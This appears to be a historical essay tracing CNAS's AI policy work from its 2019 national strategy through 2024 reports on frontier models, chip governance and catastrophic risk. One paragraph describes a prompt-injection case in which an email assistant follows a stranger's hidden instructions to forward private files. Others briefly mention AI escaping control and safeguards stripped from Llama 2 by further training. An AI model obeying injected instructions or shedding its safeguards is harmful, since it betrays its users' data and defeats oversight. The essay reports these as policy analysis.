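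### The national strategy of December 2019

On December 17, 2019, CNAS published the strategy it had called for, *The American AI Century*. Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen led the work. The report makes 25 recommendations under seven headings, including $25 billion a year in federal money for AI research by 2025, more visas for skilled immigrants and better protection against theft by China.

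None of the 25 recommendations has "safety" in its title. Safety appears mainly in the five recommendations under the headings of norms and standards. The most relevant one would create a White House subcommittee on AI standards and measurement. The subcommittee would bring together officials, academics and companies to identify risks and design tests, and would write guidelines to help agencies and companies judge the risks of what they build. The proposal extends AI assurance to civilian products such as self-driving cars.

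Rasser and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into three types in a single paragraph. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, and accidents happen when a system behaves in unexpected ways. Structural risks arise when AI changes the political, economic or social environment for the worse. That environment can also affect AI, because competition to develop it first may push people to take shortcuts on safety. These categories could include catastrophe from a general-purpose model, but the examples that follow are facial recognition, which threatens civil liberties, and synthetic media, which can spread disinformation. China's surveillance and detention of Uyghurs receive much more space than accidents.

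The most far-reaching proposal was to restrict exports of the machines that make chips. China depended on foreign chips and wanted to produce its own, but it needed imported equipment to do so. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 percent of the world market in that equipment, and one Dutch company was the only supplier of the machines needed for the newest chips. If the three governments restricted sales together, China would find it hard to catch up. Schmidt had said at the 2017 summit that AI had no equivalent of fissile material, but Rasser and colleagues had identified a physical input that a few governments could withhold, and they proposed doing so to keep America's lead.

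The strategy was designed for competition, so the fact that it omits some dangers doesn't prove that CNAS had stopped thinking about them. Still, its tone differed from that of the task force's first day. According to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020), Work told the audience at the January launch, "We want America to win the AI technology race." He also cited a survey in which only 19 percent of large companies said they were taking steps to reduce the risks of unexplainable or unreliable AI, and said there was "a long way to go".

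Scharre counted this as the program's sixth report on AI and thanked the task force for contributing to all the work. He recalled that, not long before, people who talked about AI in Washington came across as having watched too many science fiction films. This may be one reason CNAS authors kept to existing systems, since researchers who wanted officials to take AI seriously could lose credibility by bringing up a machine that escapes its makers. Scharre didn't make this connection himself.

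### The AI and International Stability project

A second line of work examined the harm that military competition could do. *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project* describes a two-year effort supported by a grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. CNAS warned that a "headlong rush" into security uses of AI could endanger international stability or start a race to the bottom on AI safety. CNAS planned to hold workshops, commission papers and bring together academics, business people and officials, in the hope of founding a field of study.

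CNAS lists seven commissioned papers, on military purchasing, nuclear communication systems, attacks that fool military AI, systems that learn to deceive, the balance between attack and defense, Russia's AI program and the publication of AI research. Most of these subjects are plainly military. The paper on publication is the closest to CNAS's later concerns. It appeared shortly before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, after nearly a year of controversy over whether to release it. GPT-2 was an early member of the family of general-purpose models that CNAS would study from 2023. The paper dealt with how a company should handle such a model, and specifically with who should have access to the research, which is a question about misuse.

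Horowitz and Scharre published the project's main report, *AI and International Stability*, on January 12, 2021. It groups the risks into three kinds. The first comes from broad features of AI that could change warfare, for example by speeding up combat, as CNAS authors had described in 2018. The second comes from the limits of machine learning, which could make an unintended war more likely. A brittle warning system, for instance, might encounter conditions missing from its training data and report an attack that isn't happening. The third comes from particular missions in which any use of AI could be dangerous, above all nuclear operations.

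Horowitz and Scharre propose confidence-building measures as a remedy. They argue that all countries share an interest in preventing a war nobody intended, so even rivals may find some common rules worth having. One example is a standard for notifying other states about AI-enabled systems. A navy might announce that it is about to send uncrewed ships through a disputed sea. If one then swerved toward a foreign vessel, the other side's officers would have some reason to suspect a malfunction and ask before they fired.

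Horowitz and Scharre concede that such measures won't solve every problem. A notice helps only if the other side believes it, and an outside observer can't tell how much of a ship's behavior its software decides. The measures can slow a crisis between two governments that are both trying to avoid war, but they would do little about a model that its own developers could no longer stop, because that loss of control would happen inside one organization.

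Horowitz and Scharre take one kind of catastrophe seriously, an accidental war between nuclear powers that AI might help cause. That danger had been on the program's agenda since 2017, under the topic of crisis stability.

### Helen Toner and the links to safety research

CNAS held an online discussion of confidence-building measures on March 5, 2021. The *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) lists Horowitz, Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute, and Helen Toner. Toner, who had investigated Danzig's first grant, was by then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

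Toner divided the risks of military competition in AI into two large categories, "especially from a strategic stability point of view". CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) records one of them as proliferation, or the risk of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. Her obvious example was autonomous drones. The discussion therefore included mass casualties from a weapon that people might build and spread.

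Her presence shows that CNAS had been linked since at least 2017 to people who worked on the larger dangers of AI. The link came through individuals and papers like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It did not amount to a safety research program, for which CNAS would have needed its own staff and money.

### Open Philanthropy's small grants, 2020 and 2021

In October 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $24,350 for planning and $116,744 for Scharre's projects. In September 2021 it added $101,187 for a working group on militarized AI.

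The three grants total $242,281, slightly less than Danzig's first grant. Unlike that grant, the planning money paid people to work out what they might do next. Open Philanthropy was now making a small investment in the future work of the director of CNAS's AI program.

The grants don't show who first proposed a turn toward catastrophic risks from AI. The stated purpose of the September 2021 grant was to bring people together to discuss military AI, which was still the subject CNAS knew best.

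## The AI Safety and Stability project of 2022

In July 2022, ten months after it paid for the working group on military AI, Open Philanthropy made CNAS a much larger grant of $4,816,710 over three years for "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance". In April 2024 it raised the total to $5,149,398, the figure in *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

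The five earlier grants to CNAS, starting with Danzig's in 2017, totaled $902,633. The new grant was more than five times that amount. Spread evenly, it came to about $1.6 million a year, roughly 12 percent of CNAS's 2023 budget.

Open Philanthropy made the award under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. That label shows which danger the funder hoped to reduce, but it is weak evidence of what CNAS would study, because the 2021 working group had the same label. According to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*, that group was to spend 18 months looking for confidence-building measures on military AI, with experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. CNAS's own description is a better guide to what the 2022 project covered.

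### The announcement of August 17, 2022

CNAS (2022) announced a "new, multi-year project on artificial intelligence (AI) safety and stability" the month after the award, and credited Open Philanthropy with making it possible. It listed three main lines of work:

- anticipating, preventing and mitigating catastrophic AI failures;
- improving the Defense Department's processes for ensuring safe, secure and trusted AI;
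- understanding and shaping opportunities for compute governance.

The project would involve five CNAS programs: Technology and National Security; Defense; Indo-Pacific Security; Transatlantic Security; and Energy, Economics, and Security. It could therefore draw on people who knew the Pentagon, China, the European allies and export controls, as well as the technology staff who had run the 2017 initiative.

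CNAS now named catastrophic failure as a subject of one of its projects, but did not say what would count as catastrophic. The rest of the text is about armed forces and intelligence agencies. CNAS wrote that nations were investing in AI to improve them, although the technology had serious weaknesses and might fail in unexpected ways. Because militaries react to one another, one country's choices could also make others less secure. Scharre called AI "powerful but brittle" and wanted it to be reliable as nations brought it into national security work. Most of this was already in the 2018 primer and the 2021 report on stability.

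CNAS described the project's purpose as improving safety and stability "in national security applications". It did not mention frontier models, general AI, misalignment, or the companies that build AI. The phrase "catastrophic AI failures" is broad enough to include a general-purpose model that its developers can't stop, but the stated purpose fits other failures much better, such as a warning system that reports a missile attack that isn't happening, or a fleet of drones that all make the same mistake.

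The announcement is only about 300 words long, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody at CNAS was thinking about such models. But it does show that CNAS introduced the project to its usual audience as a continuation of its military work.

Compute governance, one of the three lines of work, fits that introduction poorly. CNAS gave better assurance, norms for responsible adoption, and confidence-building measures as examples of what might reduce the risks. Compute governance appears only in the list of lines of work, and CNAS did not explain how it would make a military system less brittle.

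### How the funder described the same risks

Open Philanthropy had a different starting point in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its general account of the focus area. It wrote that machines might come to outperform humans "in many or nearly all intellectual domains" over the coming decades, and that misuse, accidents or harmful effects on society could then plausibly become global catastrophes. It added that confident forecasts were difficult or impossible, and it did not mention armed forces. When it renamed the focus area in October 2025, it wrote in what is now Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) that the vast majority of the work it funded still aimed to reduce catastrophic risk.

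CNAS described brittle systems used by militaries, while its funder, Open Philanthropy, described machines that surpass people at most mental work. The two descriptions are compatible, and Open Philanthropy had explained why before it made the grant. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which it wrote in the winter after the 2020 election, set out its aim of reducing catastrophic risks from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But Open Philanthropy expected much of the work it paid for to deal with "more immediate, tractable issues". It had to believe that the work would eventually improve the odds of a good outcome, but the people doing the work did not need to be interested in transformative AI.

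The definition also covers systems that are not highly capable. In Open Philanthropy's example, the United States and Russia automate key parts of nuclear command with a few narrow systems, which then become the main cause of a large nuclear war. Those systems would count as transformative because of the damage they caused. Open Philanthropy said it hoped this scenario was very unlikely, and that it might not be typical of the risks it would focus on. Still, a CNAS study of AI in nuclear forces could fit both organizations' descriptions of the work.

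Open Philanthropy wanted better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems, and wanted more people to understand how hard such assurance is to get. One of the papers it had funded for this purpose was a study of Pentagon testing by Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS, and colleagues. Open Philanthropy was much less sure about other goals, such as tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by favoring developers in countries with lower safety standards.

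The same essay opens with a precedent that helps explain the appeal of a defense think tank. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Ash Carter, who helped write it, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president. The senators' law later funded the dismantling of more than 7,600 warheads. CNAS is well placed to follow the same route from grant to expert report to law because its staff move in and out of the Pentagon. This explanation of the 2022 award is inferred from the essay, since Open Philanthropy published no detailed reasons for making it.

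The 2022 project has a more direct link to Open Philanthropy's 2020 planning grant, which paid CNAS to explore "possible projects related to AI governance". The project may have come out of that planning, but neither organization has said so, or said who proposed which line of work.

### Why compute governance was new

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks in data centers. Anyone with a program can copy it in seconds, but chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, so a government can count them, license their sale or withhold them. Control over chips therefore gives a government some control over who can train a large model, even before anyone decides what the model is for.

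In 2022, most developers using computing on this scale were companies. Unlike a Pentagon testing rule, which covers only the Pentagon's own systems, a rule on large data centers applies to commercial laboratories that have never sold a weapon. This third line of work therefore brought commercial developers into a project that CNAS had otherwise described in military terms.

CNAS reports on national power had already discussed hardware. One in 2018 observed that few organizations could afford to train the most advanced systems, and one in 2019 proposed restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China. In 2022 CNAS included control over computing in a project on safety.

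The project did not define compute governance at the time. The current project page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, describes it as a way to govern computing hardware "and, by extension, the most capable frontier AI systems". CNAS wrote this explicit link to frontier models years later, so it can't show what the staff had in mind in August 2022.

Better evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report CNAS (2022) released on October 12 about whether states could agree to limit military AI. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked at attempts to restrain weapons, from the medieval ban on crossbows to modern treaties, and concluded that success depends on whether states want restraint and whether it is practical. Whether states want it depends mostly on how they weigh a weapon's usefulness against its horror. For restraint to be practical, they need a clear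 line, such as "no gas", and a way to check whether others are keeping to it.

AI is difficult on both counts. "No AI" would be about as clear as a nineteenth-century promise of no industrialization, and a missile with intelligent software can look exactly like one without it. Scharre and Lamberth considered four ways around the second problem:

- Inspectors could examine the software, but a state could update it after they left.
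- States could limit features that outsiders can see. They might ban all small armed drones, for instance, instead of only the intelligent ones.
- States could agree on how autonomous systems behave, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. This wouldn't work for nuclear command, which rivals can't observe.
- States could restrict the chips and large-scale computing that AI systems need.

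On the last option, Scharre and Lamberth noted that leading AI laboratories had invested heavily in large-scale computing. They were unsure whether the research was worth its cost or how long the trend could last, and said that more efficient methods might make training cheaper and so weaken any control over it. (The trend did last, and by 2026, according to CNAS, chip production was limiting how fast anyone could add computing power.) As evidence that such control can work, they cited the Chinese company Huawei, which the United States cut off in 2020 from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the American equipment used to make them. They also warned that export controls can push a country to build its own industry, making the technology harder to control.

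The AI laboratories therefore appear in this report as large buyers of computing, and restricting them would serve to enforce an agreement between armed forces. Scharre and Lamberth use "general-purpose" to mean that AI, like electricity, has many uses, not that a single model can do many things. Open Philanthropy supported the report "in part", but neither the report nor its press release names the new project, so the report may have begun as separate work.

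### The order of events

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, CNAS had already received its grant and had been describing the project in public for about three months. The excitement over ChatGPT can't have caused either step, though earlier models might have influenced the people involved.

CNAS's *Sharper* (2022), a round-up of its AI work, was published on October 19, shortly before ChatGPT's release. It opened with the new American export controls on chips for China and the arms control report. The safety project came further down, described in the same words about military and intelligence uses as in August. Just above it was a report in which Robert Work proposed principles for autonomous weapons, partly to make "loss of control of the system", meaning the weapon, less likely.

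The round-up also linked to "AI and the Future of War", an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk with Scharre as the guest. Despite that title, the episode's description began, "AI safety is having a moment." Interest in AI safety was evidently growing before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

### Publications up to March 2023

The list of publications on CNAS's project page is an imperfect record of what the grant produced. It includes work from before the launch, such as the 2021 report on stability and *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), a March 2022 article on the Pentagon's approach to responsible AI, and it omits the arms control report. The list has nothing from the project's first five months, then six items between January 13 and March 2, 2023, of which five are short articles and one is an annotated policy document.

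The first, *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (Foreign Policy, 2023), took up the hardware question. It criticized the October 2022 export controls, arguing that a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them. It favored keeping China dependent on American technology and retaining the power to cut it off when necessary. This argument develops the arms control report's warning about export controls. However, the article is about leverage over China, which a government could use to stay ahead as easily as to make AI safer.

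Two items dealt with armed robots and the rules for approving them. *How 'Killer Robots' Can Help Us Learn from Mistakes Made in AI Policies* (The Hill, 2023) discussed San Francisco, where the city's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for lethal force, then unanimously reversed the decision a week later. The article blamed hurried procedures and cited the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as an example of careful deliberation. As far as readers knew, the directive was still being revised, but the revised version took effect on January 25, the day the article appeared.

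Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, then went through the new directive passage by passage. The Pentagon now required limits on the area as well as the time in which an autonomous weapon operates. Senior officials had to review a weapon again if a change to its software or mission took it outside what they had approved. The Pentagon would also monitor weapons in service for changes that call for more testing, which Scharre welcomed as an answer to brittleness. He also noted that testing now had to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon would work as expected, a softer requirement than the earlier one to "ensure" that it would.

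This is an example of the project's second line of work, and it shows how much that work could cover. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon. If a navy used a general-purpose model only to plan its patrols, the model would not need a review under these rules. It could need one if the navy built it into an autonomous weapon.

*AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, published in Lawfare on March 2, 2023, discussed the Pentagon's October 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It called the promise a valuable first step that other nuclear powers should follow, but warned that such promises depend on circumstances. If one country began to automate its nuclear forces, others might feel they had to do the same. The "catastrophe" in the title is nuclear war, which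 CNAS had been writing about in connection with AI for years.

The remaining two items, which the list places between February 6 and March 2, concerned authoritarian governments. One urged democracies to set norms against abuses of AI like China's. The other, "Generative AI Could Be an Authoritarian Breakthrough in Brainwashing", was the only one of the six mainly about the kind of model behind ChatGPT. It recommended investing in ways to counter the coming waves of propaganda, a danger posed by governments using models that work as intended.

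## Frontier models enter the program's work, 2023 and 2024

In the spring of 2023, CNAS was writing mostly about military AI and competition with China. By August 2024, its researchers had advised the White House on frontier models, proposed ways to govern the chips used to train them, and written two long reports on how AI might contribute to a catastrophe. The change first appears in its publications from the summer of 2023, about a year after the grant for the safety and stability project and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

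### Commentary after ChatGPT

On CNAS's project page, most of the commentaries that follow the March 2023 article on nuclear weapons are undated, and the list is only roughly chronological. Several continue older work. In one, CNAS authors urged Washington and Beijing to go beyond unilateral statements and develop shared confidence-building measures for military AI. In another, they warned that an American political declaration on military AI could "die on the vine" unless the United States worked hard to win over other countries. A third covered AI agents that had outperformed people at command and control, and two more discussed how to stay ahead of China.

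"Hijacked AI Assistants Can Now Hack Your Data" was about general-purpose AI used by ordinary people. CNAS told early adopters that they were the subjects of a large-scale experiment with a new kind of cyberattack. For example, an assistant that reads its owner's email might follow instructions in a stranger's message to forward private files. The doctored stop signs in CNAS's 2018 primer exploited a similar weakness, since in both cases an attacker controls the system's input. The harm was limited to one person's data, though, and fell well short of a catastrophe.

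Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS published "China Is Flirting with AI Catastrophe" in Foreign Affairs on May 30, 2023. In the passage that CNAS quoted to promote the article, they warn that autonomous weapons and war at machine speed could be devastating for humanity, and that China's use of AI against the Uyghurs "already amounts to a catastrophe". Neither danger requires a general-purpose model. Militaries could build the weapons with narrow AI, and facial recognition is enough for much of the surveillance of Uyghurs.

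### The first texts on frontier models, July 2023

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the country's AI priorities should be. CNAS researchers responded with a paper focused on "frontier" systems, which they described as general-purpose foundation models at the frontier of capabilities and risks. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. To manage the national security risks, the researchers recommended measures for each stage of a model's life, from technical safety research to evaluations around its release, and discussed what regulators should do.

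The other text was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Tim Fist of CNAS, Markus Anderljung and others. They acknowledged that foundation models could help in education, medicine and science, but wrote that the risks of existing models, together with forecasts of progress, had "rightfully stimulated calls for increased oversight". Among other measures, they proposed that developers keep responding to new information about a model's capabilities and uses after releasing it.

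The two July texts are the best candidates for the first CNAS work to treat a general-purpose model as a possible source of catastrophe. Both deal with what a model can do, regardless of who owns it, and their remedies apply to the company that builds it. The early 2023 article on generative AI and "brainwashing" was also about such models, but the danger it described was propaganda by authoritarian governments. Choosing the July texts is still a matter of judgment, because CNAS described them in terms of national security and public safety and did not use the word "catastrophe". *Frontier AI Regulation* also had many authors from outside CNAS, so it is better evidence of what Fist was working on than of what the whole program had decided to study.

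On July 26, 2023, CNAS featured both texts in a collection with the same name as the project, *Sharper: AI Safety and Stability*. In the introduction, CNAS asks whether AI needs an international watchdog, how the United States should regulate cutting-edge models, and whether America can win the AI race. A report on military AI and the rivalry with China comes first, followed by the White House response, *Frontier AI Regulation*, and comments by the project's researchers on safety commitments that the White House had just obtained from leading AI companies.

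Five of the 11 entries in the AI safety collection are about general-purpose models and how to govern them, three are about military AI, two are about restricting China's access to chips, and one is Drexel and Kelley's article. Chip controls and arms control had come first in the October 2022 round-up, nine months earlier.

In his contribution to the collection, an article in Foreign Policy, Scharre wrote that the balance of power would depend on whether AI ended up in a few hands, like nuclear weapons, or in many, like smartphones. Only large companies could afford the hardware to train models like ChatGPT, but earlier AI models had spread freely online. He returned to this question in 2024.

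CNAS also held a series of summer workshops on frontier regulation with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Helen Toner worked. According to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, the participants came from universities, civil society and industry, and included both skeptics and supporters of regulation. They discussed, among other questions, how a regulation should define the models it covers. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors. They knew how such models worked, but their employers would have to follow the rules, and CSET warned that powerful incumbents might capture the regulators.

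The formal advice on frontier models that CNAS published went to the executive branch in writing. It includes its response to the White House and Caleb Withers's answer to a February 2024 Commerce Department request about models with widely available weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Neither the July collection nor the project page lists any testimony to Congress, though someone from CNAS may still have testified.

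### The AI Governance Forum and the federal consortium

On November 30, 2023, CNAS launched the AI Governance Forum, where people from government, industry and universities were to study the risks and opportunities of AI and "together develop solutions to harness AI's potential" (CNAS, 2023). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, chaired the forum.

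The announcement does not specify AI's "potential risks", so the list of 24 other members is more informative. Work, Sewall, Scharre, Lynne Parker and Christopher Heinz had served on the 2018 task force. Booz Allen Hamilton and Leidos, two large government contractors, each had a member, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. The forum therefore included most of the leading American developers of frontier models and the chip designer that supplied much of their hardware.

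Unlike the initial task force, the forum included people from organizations concerned with dangers to humanity as a whole. Ben Garfinkel came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Jess Whittlestone from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Emilia Javorsky from the Future of Life Institute, which had called in March 2023 for a pause on giant AI experiments. Miles Brundage, the member from OpenAI, had led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that Scharre and Allen helped write. Their membership is evidence of regular contact between CNAS and people who took catastrophe from AI seriously, though it doesn't show that the forum discussed the subject.

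CNAS did not name a funder for the forum, although it names the safety project's grantmaker on that project's page. It later renamed the forum the *AI Leadership Forum*, which aims to develop solutions "to secure U.S. leadership in this transformative technology". Krishnamoorthi and most of the original members remained.

CNAS (2024) announced on February 8, 2024, that it had joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had set up three months earlier. The consortium was to develop methods for evaluating AI systems and making them safer. Scharre said the country had to "advance the science of measuring and evaluating AI safety" to gain the full benefits of AI. In 2018 he and Horowitz had asked for more testing of systems in national security settings, whereas the consortium's work covered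 AI in general, including commercial models. Membership alone is weak evidence of CNAS's priorities because more than 200 organizations joined.

CNAS's descriptions of its AI work changed more slowly than the work itself. Its general AI page lists both the safety project and the forum, but the page's introduction is about nations investing in AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. It does not mention CNAS's newer work on commercial models.

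### Governing models through chips and computing

The first large report of 2024 was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Fist and Withers. CNAS (2024) released it on January 8 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Aarne, Fist and Withers worried that "irresponsible actors" could use broadly capable AI for mass surveillance, cyberattacks or the design of new biological weapons. Export controls on chips were a poor defense by themselves because smugglers were already getting around them, and stricter controls would hurt American companies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without American technology.

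Their alternative was to build the means of enforcement into the chips. They describe two functions:

- **Verification.** A protected area of the chip keeps a trustworthy record of what the chip has done. A developer could use it to prove how much computing went into a model, for example, without revealing the model or its data.
- **Operating licenses.** A security module stops the chip from working unless it has a valid license, which the manufacturer or a regulator must renew from time to time. If a smuggler resold the chip, the regulator could refuse to renew the license.

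Phones and data centers already use similar features, for instance to block unauthorized apps. But the designers of these features seldom plan for a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory, as a foreign government might. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop features that could withstand such an attacker. Even then, somebody would have to keep track of who owned the chips and perhaps inspect them for tampering. The three asked the White House to set up a working group under NIST, and suggested that the Commerce Department give companies that added the features easier access to export markets.

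The most immediate use of such chips would be to enforce export controls against China. Aarne, Fist and Withers also wanted them to be used in the longer term to enforce regulations or international agreements on the training and deployment of large models. Fist gave an example in a Wired article, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024). A chip could block the deployment of a model until the developer had run a particular safety evaluation and the model had scored above a certain threshold.

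In October 2022, Scharre and Lamberth considered limits on chips as a way to verify agreements on military AI. By January 2024, CNAS authors were proposing a physical means of holding commercial developers to a safety rule, which was new for the program. The mechanism doesn't determine what the rule should be, and a government could use it just as easily to preserve its lead over a rival.

On March 5, 2024, Scharre (2024) argued in *What an American Approach to AI Regulation Should Look Like*, an article for Time, that the United States must take its own approach to regulating AI. Eight days later, CNAS published *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a long report in which Scharre (2024) forecast how much computing frontier models would use. He emphasized the dangers of misuse and proliferation. Scharre predicted that models able to find flaws in software or explain dangerous chemistry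 and biology would soon be cheap enough for many more people to train, and that some developers would give them away.

Scharre's forecast relied on measurements by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The computing used to train the largest models was doubling about every seven months. Algorithms were also improving, so the computing needed to reach the same performance halved every eight or nine months. He multiplied the two trends to get "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts the gains from better algorithms.

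Scharre projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, frontier models could be trained with a million times the effective compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That would take a thousandfold increase in computing, multiplied by a thousandfold improvement in algorithms. At the rates he reported, a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would take just under six years for computing and about seven for algorithms. He expected growth to slow as the cost of a training run approached the most a private company could pay, in the tens of billions of dollars, but he admitted that his assumption about how fast it would slow was arbitrary.

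In the headline of its press release, CNAS (2024) made the stronger claim that AI models would be "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". Effective compute measures what goes into training, and abilities don't grow in proportion to it. Scharre cited research in which scores on broad tests followed an S-shaped curve as models grew. His forecast also allowed for a date later than 2030.

Under the same trends, Scharre calculated, the cost of training a model at any fixed level of ability was falling about a thousandfold every five years. If the export controls worked perfectly, a developer in China that could buy only older chips might pay ten times as much as its rivals to train a model by 2027. Even so, it would need only two or three more years to match what had once been a frontier model. It might not need to train a model at all, because Meta and others released theirs for anyone to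 download. One developer had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 with just 19 hours of training.

Scharre concluded that limits on computing would slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not stop it. He recommended that governments also regulate the models themselves, for example through export controls on some trained models. He wanted a regulatory framework in place before anyone had been harmed, because legislation is slow and new abilities are hard to predict. Waiting for concrete harm, he wrote, would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". In 2024 Scharre, the head of CNAS's AI work, was asking for binding rules on commercial models, whereas its 2019 strategy had asked for guidelines to help companies judge risks.

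A 2024 Lawfare commentary on the duties of frontier developers, which CNAS reposted in May, gave another reason not to rely on companies to regulate themselves. If one company neglects safety, its competitors have less reason to take precautions. CNAS's earlier warnings of a race to the bottom had mostly concerned security uses of AI, whereas this commentary concerned competition among the laboratories that build the most advanced models.

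### Catastrophe as a national security problem

On June 11, 2024, Drexel and Withers published *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer on the subject that CNAS had named in its 2022 announcement but never defined. The primer classifies crises by how well governments can cope. An emergency needs a local response, and a disaster needs a regional one. A catastrophe needs a response from the highest levels of the state, which can't manage it at first, and it causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential crisis would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

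Drexel and Withers thought that catastrophic risks were getting lost between two louder debates, one about bias and discrimination in existing systems and the other about extinction. To explain how a catastrophe might come about, they grouped the findings of earlier research under four headings:

- **New capabilities.** A model might acquire dangerous abilities, including some that its developers neither planned nor noticed.
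- **Technical failures.** The system might pursue the wrong goal, escape control, fail in new conditions or fall for an attacker's tricks.
- **Integration into complex systems.** Operators might trust a machine's output over their own judgment, or a fault might spread through closely linked systems before anyone could stop it.
- **Conditions of development.** Competition, weak safety cultures and low spending on safety research might lead companies and countries to release faulty systems.

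They expected a catastrophe to be most likely when several of these problems occurred together.

Much of this would have been familiar to CNAS's readers. In 2016 Scharre had used Perrow's theory of accidents in closely linked systems, and the 2018 primer had covered wrong goals, brittleness and attacks. Drexel and Withers also chose examples that national security officials already worried about. AI might speed up the production of biological weapons, automated trading might bring down the financial system, or an AI-enabled command system might start an accidental exchange of strikes. In each case AI makes a known danger worse, so an existing agency would have some responsibility for it.

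The examples also show that "AI catastrophe" covered more than catastrophes from frontier models, since a trading program or a warning system can be narrow AI. General-purpose models appear mainly under the heading on new capabilities and in a recommendation that the government support better testing of what foundation models can do.

Drexel and Withers set aside the argument that AI might cause human extinction, neither accepting nor rejecting it. They argued that catastrophic risks deserved more attention from national security officials because these risks were less speculative, the abilities that might cause them were closer, and many were variants of dangers the government already prioritized. The first two reasons bear on which danger is likely to come sooner. The third is a good reason to expect officials to act, but it doesn't bear on how likely a danger is, since a danger can be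 likely even if no agency is responsible for it.

They treated loss of control differently, accepting it as a subject for policymakers by listing it, alongside misalignment, as one of six technical problems. Under their definition, a model that its developers could no longer stop would cause a catastrophe if it did enough damage, even if it didn't threaten human survival. But none of their leading examples involves such a model. In 2024 CNAS counted loss of control among the dangers of AI, but it was not the main concern of any CNAS report.

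Drexel and Withers wrote that existing systems based on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, did not yet significantly change the risk of catastrophe in any one domain, "at least not in any obvious ways". They saw this as a chance to make AI safer before governments and companies put it to dangerous uses. They also warned officials against focusing so much on the worst cases that the country gave up an indispensable technology.

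Their boldest claim was that AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because its government was speeding up AI development, had handled past crises badly and censored news of accidents. These are plausible reasons to expect an accident there to go uncorrected and grow, but weaker evidence about where a dangerous model would first appear. Three months earlier, Scharre had given three examples of current frontier models, all from American companies.

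Another CNAS commentary, "To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller", had different priorities. CNAS summarizes it as a warning that AI tools were already threatening people's health, in incidents that "are not theoretical, nor are they projections of long-term dangers". Its title implies that paying attention to small failures is how to prevent large ones. Drexel and Withers, by contrast, counted debate about present harms among the reasons officials overlooked catastrophes. Some remedies would serve both views, since a company that tests its models carefully may catch both harmful medical advice and dangerous capabilities in biology.

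In CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, published on August 13, 2024, Drexel and Withers applied their four headings to biological risk alone. They examined whether AI would soon help terrorists build biological weapons, as leading politicians and executives had warned. They found that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been "marginal". They worried most that foundation models might help a small group work out why an experiment had failed, because repeated laboratory failures are one of the main obstacles to making such a weapon.

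They reported that experts disagreed about how close the danger was. Some pointed out that making, storing and spreading a biological weapon is much harder than it looks, and that no major attack had occurred in recent decades despite constant warnings. Others pointed to experiments in which scientists had built dangerous viruses from ingredients that anyone could buy. Drexel and Withers declined to predict a date and named four developments to watch:

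- how well foundation models give instructions for advanced experiments;
- how far automated and remote-controlled laboratories reduce the need for skill;
- research on why some genetic groups are more vulnerable to a disease;
- progress in engineering viruses precisely.

The report recommended that companies that make DNA to order screen their customers more strictly, and that foundation models be tested regularly for what they could contribute at each stage of making a weapon. In the long term, it suggested considering licensing for a narrow set of biological design tools if those tools began to show catastrophic abilities. The report was the project's first detailed examination of a route from general-purpose models to mass casualties, one that depends on a person who wants to do harm and a model that helps.

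CNAS held public panels on both reports. It presented *Catalyzing Crisis* as the project's latest report in its account of the July panel, *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security*, but still described the project's purpose as safety and stability "in national security applications". It used the same phrase for the August panel on biology.

### Counting the project's publications

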